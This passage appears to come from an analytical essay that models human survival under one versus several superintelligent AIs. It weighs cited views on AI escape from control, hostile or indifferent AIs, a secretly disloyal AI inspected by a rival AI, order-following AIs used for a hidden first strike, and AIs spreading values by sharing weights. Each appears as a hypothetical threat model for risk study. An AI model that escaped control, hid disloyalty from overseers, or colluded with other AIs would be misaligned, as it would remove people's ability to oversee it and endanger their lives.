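Christiano's view requires the AIs to be much better at getting along, which is what he worries about most. At his lowest figure for p, one AI is safer than five if the five have less than a 68% chance of both making a deal and keeping the peace. A higher p would raise that threshold. Greenblatt's 68% is harder to fit into this comparison because it already accounts for the possibility of several AIs racing. His figure for a single AI with no competitors would presumably be higher, which would leave even less room for rivals to improve the odds.

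Wei Dai and Thane Ruthenis expect AIs to settle with each other, so they would put the chance of peace high. But the AIs they describe don't care about humans, and if p is zero, peace among the AIs would not save humans. Andrew Critch's factory stories are closer to the second case, because one AI that keeps building is enough to kill everyone, even if the AIs have a treaty against war.

The case for trade doesn't depend on any AI caring about humans. Thompson's (2025) model, discussed earlier, has a superintelligence that wants human output. He argues that competition between such AIs would also limit how much they took, because humans could flee from a greedy one to a rival.

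To include Thompson's view, we can let p be the chance that an AI has any sufficient reason to spare humans, selfish or not. Thompson's reason would be highly correlated between AIs, because whether human work is worth having depends mostly on technology. If machines became able to do everything people do for less, every AI would lose this reason at about the same time, and humans would have no generous AI to flee to. Guive Assadi's argument from property law doesn't have this weakness, since each AI wants its own property to be safe whether or not humans are useful. But it fits the formula badly, because the AIs' reason to respect the law comes from there being many of them, so p itself would rise with n.

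### If humans control the leading AI

These calculations all assume that the AIs have escaped control. If a government or company holds the advantage and its AI obeys, most people's survival depends on what that government or company does and whether it stays in control. Rival AIs then matter insofar as they would weaken or strengthen that control.

Seth Herd thinks that having more rival AIs could be disastrous. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, he supposes that developers learn to build AIs that follow orders, and that more and more people then control AIs that can improve themselves. Any of these people could order an AI to hide, build self-copying factories, perhaps underground or far from Earth, and keep improving until it had a working weapon. Whoever attacked first would probably win. Herd compares this to a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma with a growing number of players,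 in which the most vicious player has the advantage.

The chance of avoiding such an attack falls quickly as the number of controllers grows. Suppose that each has an independent 0.5% chance of launching one in any year. The chance of getting through twenty years without an attack is then 61% with five controllers and less than 1% with fifty. Herd likewise thinks people could survive for a while with a handful of AIs under different governments, as they have so far with nine nuclear powers, but not indefinitely.

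He expects the first groups to control such AIs to see this danger and try to stop others from building more, even at some risk. He hopes they would declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with their AIs using as little force as possible, and share the benefits widely enough for other governments to accept it. Under this plan, a few cooperating rivals could protect everyone by keeping n small.

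Rivals could also help a human holder keep control of its own AI. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the holder's AI is secretly disloyal, and the holder has a competitor's AI inspect it. If the inspector has an independent 90% chance of being honest and, when honest, finds disloyalty half the time, the chance of undetected disloyalty falls to 5.5%. If the same training methods had made both AIs disloyal, the inspector would not report the problem and the risk would remain 10%. A rival government might also protect people from the holder itself, by giving them somewhere to go or by giving the holder more to lose by abusing them, but only while the holder lacks a complete advantage.

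### What the model leaves out

The model divides AIs into those that would spare humans and those that are indifferent, but some might want humans dead. If each of five AIs had an independent 4% chance of this, the chance of at least one such AI would be about 18%. Even a small chance of hostility per AI therefore adds up in a large and varied population. A hostile AI would be harder to buy off than an indifferent one, because sparing humans would mean giving up something it wanted. A caring AI might have to offer it more or fight it.

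Survival also counts as a success in the model even if humans lose their freedom. One reader of the AI Futures Project scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* describes an ending in which humans survive on Earth under the rule of a superintelligence called Consensus-1. It limits two other AIs to shares of the resources in space, with a quarter for Agent-4 and half for Deep-2. Another reader calls this a "comfortable, stagnant terrarium" whose human leaders only appear to be in control. This ending would count as a complete success in the model, but Yudkowsky and Soares would consider it a tragedy.

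Finally, the model keeps p and c fixed, but the AIs' values might change. Suppose five AIs all care about humans at first, and each has an independent 1% chance per decade of losing that concern for good. After a century, the chance that at least one still cares is above 99.99%, but the chance that all five do is 61%. Slow changes in values would therefore be a minor problem if one protector were enough, but a serious one if a single AI could destroy the habitat.

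The AIs' values might not change independently either. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge suggests that AIs could pass parts of their minds to each other, including the learned numbers that determine how they behave. He compares this to bacteria exchanging genes and thinks it could make a varied population more alike. c could then rise from near zero to near one. If concern for humans spread this way, AIs that had been indifferent might come to protect them, but if indifference spread, humans could lose all their protectors at once.
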